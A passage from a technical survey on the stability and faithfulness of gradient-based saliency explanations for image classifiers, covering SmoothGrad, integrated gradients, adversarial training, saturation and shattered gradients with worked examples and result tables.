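They then averaged robustness with a fidelity score to get an overall "Trust Score", so high stability can make up for low fidelity. The fidelity score itself doesn't reliably catch unfaithful explanations, because its formula, as published, gives the best result when removing the top features leaves the prediction unchanged.

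Ghorbani and colleagues argue that an unstable explanation can be faithful. They show how easily small changes to an image can alter a saliency map, but do not conclude that the explanation methods are broken. The gradient measures how the network responds to an infinitesimal change at one input. After a perturbation, it measures the response at a different input. The researchers point out that both measurements are correct and attribute the difference to the network's fragility.

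An explanation can change easily and still be faithful. If a network computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$, its gradient changes abruptly where the two features are equal, but on each side of that boundary it describes the effect of small changes exactly. An explanation that stayed the same across the boundary would be wrong about small changes on at least one side.

The choice of method still matters, because integrated gradients can be steadier than the plain gradient on the same network. *Position* (2026) makes a similar point about how explanations change during fine-tuning. It argues that stability is a property of a model and an explanation method together, and that researchers should not claim it for a model after testing only one method.

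### A function where the answer depends on the size of the change

Yeh and colleagues constructed a function of two features, $a$ and $b$, to show how a sensitive gradient can mislead. Let $k$ be the distance $|a - b|$ rounded down to a whole number. Then

$$f(a, b) = \begin{cases} \max(a, b) - k/2 & \text{if } k \text{ is even,} \\ \min(a, b) + (k+1)/2 & \text{if } k \text{ is odd.} \end{cases}$$

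With $a$ fixed at 20, the output stays at 16 as $b$ rises from 11.9 to 12, climbs steadily to 17 at $b = 13$, and stays there until $b = 14$. This pattern of slopes and flat stretches repeats, so raising $b$ by 2 raises the output by 1.

At $(20, 11.9)$ the output is 16 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. At $(20, 12.1)$ the output is 16.1 and the gradient is $(0, 1)$. The input and the output have barely changed, but the gradient has turned by 90 degrees. Averaging the gradient over a very large region gives about $(0.5, 0.5)$ at both points.

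Yeh and colleagues call the gradient at $(20, 11.9)$ unfaithful because it implies that $b$ is irrelevant, even though raising $b$ to 15.9 raises the output to 18. That criticism is correct for a step of 4 but not for a step of 0.05. The table compares the two explanations at both points.

| Starting point | Increase in $b$ | Actual rise in output | Rise predicted by gradient | Rise predicted by $(0.5, 0.5)$ | Squared error, gradient | Squared error, $(0.5, 0.5)$ |
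|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 11.9) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.000625 |
| (20, 12.1) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.000625 |
| (20, 11.9) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| (20, 12.1) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

For the small step, the gradient is exact at both points and the averaged explanation is slightly wrong. For the large step, the averaged explanation is exact, while the gradient is too low by 2 at one point and too high by 2 at the other. Starting from $(20, 11.9)$, the two explanations are equally accurate for a step of about 0.13.

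The theorem also shows that the gradient's instability implies high infidelity only when the test raises $b$ by 4, although the gradient is equally unstable when the test raises $b$ by 0.05. A radius of 0.2 around $(20, 11.9)$ just reaches the second point. If the test raises $b$ by 4, the predicted change in output varies by $A = 4$ within this radius, while $B$ and $B'$ are both 0.2. The worst infidelity must then be at least $(3.6/2)^2 = 3.24$, and it is 4 at both points. If the test raises $b$ by 0.05, $A$ is only 0.05, which is less than $B + B' = 0.4$, so the theorem gives no bound.

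The averaged explanation is also nearly constant. It does well on large steps because the output never differs from the average of $a$ and $b$ by more than 0.5. An arbitrary constant such as $(5, -3)$ would have equally low sensitivity but be badly wrong, so sensitivity alone cannot distinguish it from the averaged explanation.

### Debugging a model or understanding what it models

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discuss a similar choice in terms of what the user wants. They imagine an image classifier that relies consistently on the object but on background noise only for some images. The choice is whether the explanation should include the noisy pixels.

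If the user wants to trace an output back to its inputs, for example to debug the model, they think it probably should. If the user also wants to learn about whatever the model is predicting, they think the explanation should focus on features the model uses consistently across similar inputs, and they suggest it may even need to be more stable than the model itself.

That last suggestion has a drawback. If the model's behaviour changes between two inputs but the explanation does not, the explanation must be leaving something out. This may be a useful simplification for a doctor who wants to know which signs of disease matter in general. But the omitted part may be what an auditor is looking for when checking whether the model relies on background artefacts, so an explanation made more stable for the doctor could be less faithful for the auditor.

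### Stability and faithfulness come apart in experiments

In the ImageNet results of Yeh and colleagues, the explanation optimized for square removal had the lowest infidelity and the highest sensitivity. They had fitted this explanation to the same perturbations that the infidelity test used. All the explanations in the table are multiplied by the image.

| Explanation on ImageNet | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
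|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| Optimum for square removal | 1.33 | 0.04 |

A max-sensitivity of 1.33 corresponds to an angle of about 83 degrees between the maps before and after the noise, so the two were almost unrelated. This is surprising because the explanation predicted the output so accurately. On MNIST, the equivalent explanation had the lowest sensitivity of all those tested, at 0.24, so explanations with low infidelity are not consistently high or low in sensitivity.

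Yeh and colleagues fit this explanation separately to each input, so its infidelity should be low on the noisy copies too. If so, the theorem implies that the total score inside a typical square cannot have changed much more than the model's output did. The map can still change a great deal if scores move between pixels that the same squares usually cover, which may be what happened here.

Random sampling may have added to the instability. To save memory, the researchers gave each 2 by 2 block of pixels a single score, so a 224 by 224 image has 12,544 scores to estimate from 20,000 random squares. Fitting the explanation twice to the same image, with different random squares, would show how much of the change comes from sampling. Whatever the cause, the total score of a region in this map is more reliable than the pattern of pixels within it.

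A stable explanation can also score poorly on a test of faithfulness. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compared six explanation methods on six ImageNet networks. On every network, SmoothGrad had lower max-sensitivity than integrated gradients but came last of the six methods on the insertion test, which reveals pixels in order of their scores and records how quickly the model's confidence rises. On ResNet-101, SmoothGrad had a max-sensitivity of 0.14 and an insertion score of 0.18, compared with 0.69 and 0.40 for integrated gradients. The insertion test is only one measure of faithfulness, however.

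Their own method has a "temperature" setting that shows the trade-off. Raising it spreads the scores more evenly over the pixels. Up to a temperature of about 3, this improved both stability and performance on faithfulness tests. Beyond that, the explanations stayed stable but did worse on the tests, because the scores no longer distinguished informative pixels from uninformative ones.

### Comparing the explanation's change with the model's

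A large change in an explanation is easier to justify if the model's behaviour has also changed. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) argues that an explanation should vary between two inputs when the model behaves differently on them. Earlier measures, such as the Lipschitz ratio, compare the change in the explanation only with the distance between the inputs.

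Their motivating example is a small network that separates two classes of points. They added noise to a point without changing its predicted class, but for some of the noisy copies, the network's internal values were far from those of the original point and resembled those of the other class. The network may have reached the same answer in a different way, and a faithful explanation might then have to change too.

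They propose three measures, all of which start from the percentage change in each feature's score. The measures differ in what they divide this change by:

- *Relative input stability* divides by the percentage change in the input.
- *Relative representation stability* divides by the percentage change in the network's internal values, such as the outputs of a hidden layer.
- *Relative output stability* divides by the change in the logits.

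Written out, with $h$ for the vector of logits, the output version is

$$\text{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\Phi(x) - \Phi(x')}{\Phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|h(x) - h(x')\|,\ \epsilon\big)}.$$

The division in the numerator is feature by feature, and the maximum is over nearby inputs $x'$ with the same predicted class. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable explanation. If noise changes the logits by 5 and the explanation by 50 per cent, the ratio is 0.1, but it rises to 50 if the logits change by only 0.01.

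Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the three measures are connected. There is a limit to how fast a network's internal values can change as the input changes, so an explanation that is stable relative to the internal values must also be stable relative to the input, up to a constant factor. This gives an upper limit on relative input stability, which in their experiments was on average 233 per cent above the measured value.

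One study tested seven explanation methods, including a random control, on records about credit risk, bail and income. For each dataset, it explained 100 records and 50 noisy copies of each. SmoothGrad was the most stable when changes in the explanations were measured relative to changes in the model's internal values and outputs, beating the other methods by 12.7 per cent on average, but no method was completely stable. The experiments measured only stability, so they do not show that SmoothGrad was also the most faithful.

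The main objections still apply to the relative measures. A constant explanation still gets a perfect score of zero on all three. The output version can also penalize a correct gradient. In the network that computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$, a small step can move all the importance from the first feature to the second while leaving the output unchanged. The denominator is then $\epsilon$, so the score is very large.

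The representation version is more likely to detect this switch, because the hidden unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ falls to zero, a change of 100 per cent. But percentage changes are undefined when the starting value is zero, as it often is for ReLU units and gradient scores.

Recent papers use the relative measures, but often omit the versions that take the model's behaviour into account. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024) defines all three for models that recognize human activities from skeleton data. Myana and colleagues report only the input version, alongside max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz ratio. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) describes all three but studies a different kind of stability, namely how much the scores vary when a method with random steps explains the same input repeatedly. Neither Ralinirina and colleagues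 nor *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* divides by any change in the model's output. The latter presents its stability index as a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute.

Relative input stability mainly corrects for scale, which can change which method looks more stable. Myana and colleagues divide by the overall size of the explanation rather than feature by feature. On ResNet-101, SmoothGrad looked more stable than integrated gradients by max-sensitivity, with a score about a fifth as high, but less stable by relative input stability, with a score more than three times as high. The order also reversed on MobileNetV4, but not on the other four networks. Neither measure shows whether the model's behaviour changed along with the explanation.

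## Does smoothing the explanation or retraining the model help?

A developer with an unstable gradient explanation can average it over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, or retrain the model so that its gradient changes less. Both usually make explanations more stable, and in many experiments the explanations also predict the model's outputs better. But a smoothed explanation describes the model's average behaviour around an input instead of at that input, and an explanation of the retrained model does not explain the original.

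### Why averaging lowers sensitivity

Let $\Phi_k(x)$ be the average of the explanations $\Phi(z)$ at neighbours $z$ of the input, with weights $k(x, z)$ that depend only on where $z$ lies relative to $x$. Yeh and colleagues proved that

$$S_{\max}(\Phi_k, x, r) \le \int S_{\max}(\Phi, z, r)\,k(x, z)\,dz.$$

The smoothed explanation is therefore at most as sensitive as the original explanation is on average over the neighbours. If the input moves by $u$, every neighbour also moves by $u$, and the explanation at each neighbour changes by at most the max-sensitivity at that point. The length of the change in the average is at most the average length of these changes.

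Smoothing can still raise sensitivity at an input where the original explanation was unusually steady. Suppose we smooth the gradient of $\text{ReLU}(x)$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 and measure sensitivity within a radius of 0.1. At $x = 0.05$, close to the kink at 0, sensitivity falls from 1 to 0.08. At $x = 1$, it rises from 0 to 0.013 because some of the noisy samples fall on the other side of the kink.

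In the January 2019 version of their paper, Yeh and colleagues derived smoothing by finding the vector closest to the explanations of all the neighbours. If we measure closeness by squared Euclidean distance, that vector is the mean of the explanations, as in SmoothGrad. If we add up absolute differences instead, it is the median of each feature's scores, which a few extreme neighbours affect less. As the neighbourhood grows without limit, both approach the same explanation for every input.

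### When averaging makes an explanation more accurate

A second theorem by Yeh and colleagues concerns infidelity:

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi_k, f, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \text{INFD}(\Phi, f, z)\,k(x, z)\,dz.$$

To see what the constants measure, write $\Delta_I(x) = f(x) - f(x - I)$ for the actual drop in output, and use each neighbour's explanation to predict the drop at $x$. Let $M$ be the mean squared error of these borrowed predictions over all neighbours and perturbations. Then

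$$C_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{I,z}\big[(\Delta_I(z) - \Delta_I(x))^2\big]}{M}, \qquad C_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}_I\big[(I \cdot \Phi_k(x) - \Delta_I(x))^2\big]}{M}.$$

$C_1$ is large if the model responds differently to the same perturbation at different neighbours. $C_2$ is the share of the error that remains after averaging. It is small when the errors in the neighbours' explanations point in different directions and cancel, and it is 1 when they all point in the same direction, in which case averaging does not help. With $C_1 = 0.04$, for example, the denominator is 0.6, so the theorem guarantees an improvement on the local average only if $C_2$ is below 0.6.

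The paper states the theorem for $C_1$ below $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, but the bound's denominator is positive only when $C_1$ is below 1/4. At $C_1 = 0.5$ the denominator is about −0.41, so the theorem would give infidelity a negative upper bound, which is impossible because infidelity is an average of squares. The proof drops a squared term. Keeping it changes the denominator to $(1 - \sqrt{C_1})^2$, and the bound then holds for every $C_1$ below 1.

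Users will rarely know these constants, but a link between SmoothGrad and LIME gives a simpler guide to when smoothing helps. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that SmoothGrad with Gaussian noise gives the same scores as a simplified version of LIME, provided both use enough samples. This version fits a linear model to the original model's outputs on noisy inputs. Each feature's score is its covariance with the output, divided by the noise variance $\sigma^2$.

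The same identity connects SmoothGrad to infidelity. If the test perturbation $I$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the least-squares formula for the explanation with the lowest infidelity becomes

$$\phi^* = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x - I)\big],$$

which is SmoothGrad with the same $\sigma$. SmoothGrad is therefore the best possible additive explanation for random changes as large as its own noise. For much smaller changes the plain gradient is better, and larger changes require more noise. This gives users a reason to match the noise to the changes they care about, instead of choosing whichever setting produces the cleanest map.

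In the NeurIPS experiments, Yeh and colleagues averaged each explanation over 200 copies of the image, with uniform noise of up to 0.2 added to each pixel. For the plain gradient on MNIST, smoothing cut max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23, or from an angle of about 51 degrees to about 13. Infidelity fell from 4.12 to 1.84. On CIFAR-10, the gradient's max-sensitivity was 1.15 both with and without smoothing, although Yeh and colleagues claim in the text that smoothing brought an improvement everywhere.

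The sensitivity theorem does not cover explanations scaled to unit length, as these were, so this result does not contradict it. Gradients that point in different directions largely cancel, so their average is short, and scaling it back to unit length magnifies the differences that remain. Using too few samples may also have contributed, because averaging 200 independent noisy gradients shrinks their random part only about 14-fold, which may not be enough if the gradients have little in common.

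Too much smoothing can make an explanation less faithful. When Yeh and colleagues raised the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so noise of up to 2 obscures the digit, and the average then describes how the network responds to images that don't look like digits.

### Softening the activations

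SmoothGrad needs a separate gradient for every noisy copy of the input. Dombrowski and colleagues get a similar effect from one forward and one backward pass by replacing each ReLU with softplus. They do this only when computing the explanation, so the original network still makes the predictions. Softplus's sharpness parameter $\beta$ controls the amount of smoothing, and they found that a value of about 1 works well.

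Dombrowski and colleagues proved that averaging gradients over input noise and replacing ReLU with softplus can give exactly the same result for a one-layer network, $g(x) = \text{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$. Its gradient is $w$ when the unit is on and zero when it is off, so averaging over noise gives $w$ times the probability that the unit is on. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, which closely resembles a Gaussian, this probability is exactly the slope of a softplus function with sharpness $\beta/\|w\|$. The proof does not extend to deeper networks, where the same input noise affects many units together, but they found that the two methods still produced visually similar maps in those networks.

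They tested softening on the images they had altered to produce a chosen explanation map. As they lowered $\beta$, the original map reappeared for all six explanation methods. Adding more SmoothGrad noise had the same effect. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly, but this proved much harder than manipulating an unsmoothed one.

However, the explanation is then the exact gradient of the softened network, which is a different function from the network that made the prediction. At $\beta = 1$, a unit whose input is zero outputs 0.69 instead of 0, and such differences can build up over many layers.

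*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* softens the ReLUs only in the backward pass, so the network's outputs stay the same. A ReLU whose input is slightly below zero then passes back part of the signal instead of blocking all of it. The resulting map need not be the gradient of any function. The table gives average results for ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Explanation | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity | Faithfulness correlation |
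|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.95 | 83.3 | 0.24 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.64 | 66.9 | 0.33 |
| Softened backward pass | 0.12 | 6.0 | 0.39 |
| Softened backward pass, averaged over noise | 0.22 | 8.1 | 0.33 |

Softening beat SmoothGrad on all three measures, and adding noise to it made every result worse. The improvement in infidelity looks much larger than the improvement in correlation, but part of it may come from better scaling of the scores, which doesn't affect correlation, rather than a better choice of pixels.

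### What the guarantees cover

Experiments test only some inputs, so they cannot rule out another nearby input that changes a smoothed explanation much more. Agarwal and colleagues therefore sought a bound that holds for every input. They state that if the gradient's length never exceeds $G$, SmoothGrad with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ changes by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ per unit of distance between inputs, regardless of the number of features.

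That constant is too small. The function $f(x) = |x|$ has a gradient of −1 or 1, so $G = 1$, but at zero its smoothed gradient changes at a rate of about $0.80/\sigma$. Replacing 0.5 with 0.80 gives a correct guarantee:

$$\|\text{SmoothGrad}(x) - \text{SmoothGrad}(y)\| \le 0.80\,\frac{G}{\sigma}\,\|x - y\|.$$

Two vectors of length at most $G$ differ by at most $2G$, so the guarantee improves on this bound only for distances below about $2.5\sigma$, or 0.5 when $\sigma = 0.2$. The random noise that Yeh and colleagues added when measuring sensitivity was typically more than three times that long.

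The guarantee also assumes an average over infinitely many samples. Agarwal and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows with $(G/\epsilon)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. In their experiments on small networks for tabular data with at most 15 features, about 200 samples were enough to make explanations of neighbouring records almost identical.

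Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, instead guarantee how many of the top-ranked pixels, at minimum, stay at the top when the input changes slightly. Suppose we want to guarantee that at least 60 of the top 100 pixels stay there. If fewer stayed, some pixel originally ranked below 140th would have overtaken one of the top 60. Smoothing limits how far a small input change can move any score, so a large enough gap between the 60th and 140th scores rules this out.

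The guarantee was useless for ordinary SmoothGrad. With scores between 0 and 1 and the usual 50 samples, sampling error alone required the gap to be at least 0.79 on an ImageNet photograph. Using 8,192 samples reduced the sampling error from 0.395 to 0.031, but the results were still unsatisfactory.

Levine and colleagues therefore average scores of 0 or 1 across the noisy copies. In each copy, they give 1 to a fixed share of pixels with the largest gradients and 0 to the rest. The average shows how often each pixel is among the highest, but no longer how much larger one gradient is than another. The resulting ranking comes with a useful guarantee, though only of stability.

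The permitted input changes are also tiny. The ImageNet certificates plotted for different settings cover changes with a total Euclidean length of up to 0.03. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, shifts each value by about a fiftieth of a grey level. The searches by Ghorbani and colleagues could shift every value by up to 8 grey levels, for a total length of up to 12.

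Smoothing adds settings, including the amount of noise, the number of samples and the random seed. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found that many attribution methods depend heavily on such settings, and that changing the seed alone can produce a different explanation. Accuracy scores averaged over a dataset did not reveal the problem. SmoothGrad users can check for it by explaining the same input with several seeds before interpreting fine detail.

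### What smoothing removes

Smoothing also removes detail, some of which may be real. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that grainy gradient maps often reflect a ReLU network's real reliance on fine detail, sometimes on individual pixels. In their account, SmoothGrad and many other methods explain a smoother substitute for the network. They define the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradients of the network and its substitute, summed over the data.

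The substitute is usually only implicit, so they estimate the gap indirectly, as the difference in average spatial frequency between the smoothed map and the plain gradient map. Average spatial frequency measures how fine-grained a map is. The table shows their results, multiplied by 10,000, for two versions of a convolutional network on Imagenette, one with ReLU and one trained from the start with a softplus-like activation.

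| Explanation | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: gap | Softened: frequency | Softened: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

SmoothGrad lowered the average frequency by about a quarter on the ReLU network but hardly at all on the softened one, whose plain gradient was already smoother. This network was softened during training, unlike those of Dombrowski and colleagues, so the same network makes the prediction and supplies the gradient. On pretrained ImageNet models, the gap for SmoothGrad was 0.017 for ResNet-50 and only 0.001 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

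These gaps are a sign of lost detail, but they don't measure faithfulness. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, even when a user wants to know about changes far too large for it to predict. The estimate also ignores where the scores are, which Mehrpanah and colleagues present as an advantage. But if we moved every score in a map 50 pixels to the right, wrapping around at the edge, the estimated gap would be zero even though the map would highlight the wrong pixels.

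### Training the model to have a smoother gradient

Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand worst-case inputs. At each step, a search finds a small change to the training image that increases the model's error as much as possible, and the model then learns from the altered image. Yeh and colleagues connect this to gradients for a classifier with two classes. With $\ell$ for the usual logistic loss and $y$ for the correct label, they prove that

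$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f(x + \delta), y)\Big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_* + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \|\nabla^2 f(x + \delta)\|\Big].$$

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side. The middle term on the right is the largest change in the logit that the gradient permits. If each pixel may change by $\epsilon$, the norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute gradient scores. The last term penalises curvature.

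A model whose gradient and curvature are both small will therefore withstand such changes. The theorem does not imply the reverse, because lowering a quantity need not lower its upper bound. The link is clearest in a linear model, where the worst change shifts the logit by exactly $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 weights of 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.03$, tiny changes to every pixel add up to a shift of 0.92. Training the model to withstand these changes therefore directly favours smaller weights.

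Lower curvature should make a gradient explanation both more stable and more accurate. If the curvature is at most $L$, the gradient's prediction for a perturbation $I$ is wrong by at most $L\|I\|^2/2$, so the explanation's infidelity is at most $L^2\,\mathbb{E}\|I\|^4/4$. Yeh and colleagues prove a bound of the same form with a larger constant.

The best evidence that this happens in practice is in the January 2019 version of their paper. They changed random groups of 500 pixels by up to 0.5 and correlated the predicted changes in output with the actual ones. These are averages over 100 CIFAR-10 images:

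| Model | Explanation | Max-sensitivity | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Gradient | 1.32 | 0.056 |
| Ordinary | SmoothGrad | 1.25 | 0.213 |
| Adversarially trained | Gradient | 0.98 | 0.358 |
| Adversarially trained | SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.682 |

For changes this large, the ordinary network's gradient had almost no predictive value. Retraining helped more than smoothing, and combining them helped most. On MNIST, however, smoothing alone helped slightly more than retraining alone, raising the correlation from 0.632 to 0.830 rather than 0.802. Combining them raised it to 0.857.

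The benefit also grew as models became more resistant to adversarial images. Yeh and colleagues compared MNIST models that classified between 60 and 90 per cent of these images correctly. From the least to the most resistant model, the gradient's sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.76 and its correlation rose from 0.652 to 0.736. With smoothing, the correlation rose only from 0.843 to 0.858.

The NeurIPS version reports that adversarial training lowers infidelity too, but this is weaker evidence because an adversarially trained model's output changes less, which makes every explanation look more accurate. On MNIST, the infidelity of the gradient multiplied by the image fell from 2.42 to 0.36, while that of the optimal explanation for the test fell from 0.46 to 0.06. The gradient multiplied by the image therefore did no better relative to the optimum than before.

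Levine and colleagues observed that standard adversarial training did not make explanations robust. This may not conflict with the results above, because Yeh and colleagues measured sensitivity with random noise instead of a deliberate search.

The explanations before and after retraining describe different models. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 87 per cent accurate, compared with 94 per cent for the ordinary one, and it may rely on different features. A developer who has not yet released a model can choose the one that is easier to explain, but an auditor explaining a decision a bank's model has already made cannot retrain the model and present the new explanation as the reason for that decision.

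### Sparser maps that change more relative to the output

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) show in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* that adversarial training can improve one kind of stability and worsen another. They compared ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with an added block that blurs the output of an early layer. For each of three datasets, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, they explained 1,000 images that all three versions of the network had classified correctly.

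Adversarial training made the gradient maps sparser, so fewer pixels held most of the total score. It also made the maps change less when random noise was added. But relative output stability, the change in the explanation divided by the change in the logits, got worse (higher) on every dataset.

| Plain gradient | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained, with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
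| Relative output stability, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Relative output stability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Relative output stability, Imagenette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST (%) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| Accuracy, Imagenette (%) | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations can fluctuate even when the logits barely change. The measure may account for part of this result. Adversarial training makes the logits change less, so the same change in the explanation gives a higher ratio of explanation change to logit change. Sparser maps also contain more scores close to zero, where a small absolute change is a large percentage change. Both effects would be consistent with the finding that the maps themselves changed less under noise.

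Blurring recovered some of the lost stability on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette but almost none on CIFAR-10. The type of blur also mattered. For integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST, replacing the Gaussian blur with a median filter raised the instability score from 8.56 to 11.94, a worse score than with no blurring.

Adversarial training changed the faithfulness of the plain gradient only slightly. On a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels, where a higher result is better, the plain gradient went from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and stayed at 0.13 on Imagenette. Integrated gradients improved more on CIFAR-10 (0.42 to 0.49) and Imagenette (0.33 to 0.40).

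People nevertheless much preferred the new maps. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that gradient maps from the three versions made them trust the model's classification. Ratings rose from 2.02 for ordinary networks to 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring. The networks they trusted more were about 10 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones on the two datasets the students saw, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

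## Why do gradients misreport what a model relies on?

Smoothing and retraining mainly help with gradients that change too easily. Even a stable gradient that is exact for tiny input changes can mislead someone who wants to know what produced a prediction. The causes of misleading gradients are largely independent, so fixing one often leaves the others in place or introduces a new one.

### Saturation

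The function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ saturates at $x = 1$ and is flat above it, so at $x = 2$ both the gradient and gradient times input are zero. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1, which matches the output's full rise from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 1/2, and this is multiplied by the distance of 2.

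A gradient can understate an input's effect even where the function is not completely flat. In Sarpong and Commey's example, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, the output rises by 0.993 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034.

Image classifiers behave similarly. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, plotted the output of Inception V4, a convolutional network, as a photograph gradually faded in from a baseline. The output for the correct class rose early and was hardly changing by the time the photograph was complete, so the gradient at that point had little to do with how the network had reached its answer.

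Saturation can also make both gradients and occlusion miss features that duplicate each other. For $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, the gradient is $(0, 0)$. Occlusion gives both features zero because removing either one alone leaves the output at 1. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each feature one half.

The repair takes more computation. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 points on the path, and recommend checking whether the scores add up to the change in output and adding points if they don't. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid flat regions with less computation, by taking one large step from a baseline instead of many small ones. But the chain rule does not hold for large steps, so, as Sundararajan and colleagues show, these two methods can explain two networks differently even when the networks compute the same function and therefore have the same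 gradients.

Integration does not remove every effect of saturation either. Where the model's output is flat along the path, the features' contributions sum to almost zero, but individual contributions can still be large if they have opposite signs. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) therefore examines whether the steep part of the path dominates the scores, as users of the method often assume. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) treats saturation along the path as an unsolved problem and concentrates on the part where the model makes its decision.

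A zero gradient in a flat region still correctly describes the effect of small changes. The gradient is the right measure for checking whether lowering $x$ from 2 to 1.9 would affect the output, since the score of 1 from integrated gradients wrongly suggests that it would.

### Shattered gradients

In a deep ReLU network, the gradient can also change so quickly between inputs that it describes almost nothing beyond a single point. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2 for untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. With one hidden layer, neighbouring gradients were similar, and a plot of them looked like a random walk. With 24 layers, the plot looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

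The reason is that a ReLU network's gradient is a sum over all the paths through the network. Each path contributes the product of its weights, but only if every unit on it is active. Two inputs therefore have similar gradients only if they share many active paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the units in every layer, and that two inputs have a quarter of the units active in common, as if coin flips decided. Across $L$ layers, the share of paths active for one input is $(1/2)^L$, and the share active for both is $(1/4)^L$. The correlation between the two gradients is the ratio of these:

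$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}.$$

After ten layers it is about 0.001.

Two nearly identical images share far more of their active units than this, but small differences build up with depth. If, in every layer, a fraction $q$ of the units active for the first image are also active for the second, the same calculation gives a correlation of $q^L$. With $q = 0.95$, the correlation is 0.60 after 10 layers and 0.08 after 50.

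Residual networks such as ResNet-50 are much less affected, because they add each block's input to its output, which lets part of the signal bypass the ReLUs. With batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, the correlation falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network scales each block's output by 0.1 before adding the input.

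These results are for networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce shattering but left the effect of training as an open problem. Sarpong and Commey call shattering a known property of deep networks, which goes further than this evidence supports. The wide swings that Smilkov and colleagues found between two indistinguishable images are more relevant to trained classifiers, although they do not show that depth was the cause.

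Any method that uses the gradient at a single point is vulnerable to shattering. SmoothGrad is the usual remedy, but it describes the model's behaviour around the input rather than at the input itself. A developer can also choose an architecture with less shattering, but that doesn't help someone explain an existing model.

### The same predictions can come from different logits

A classifier turns its logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

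$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

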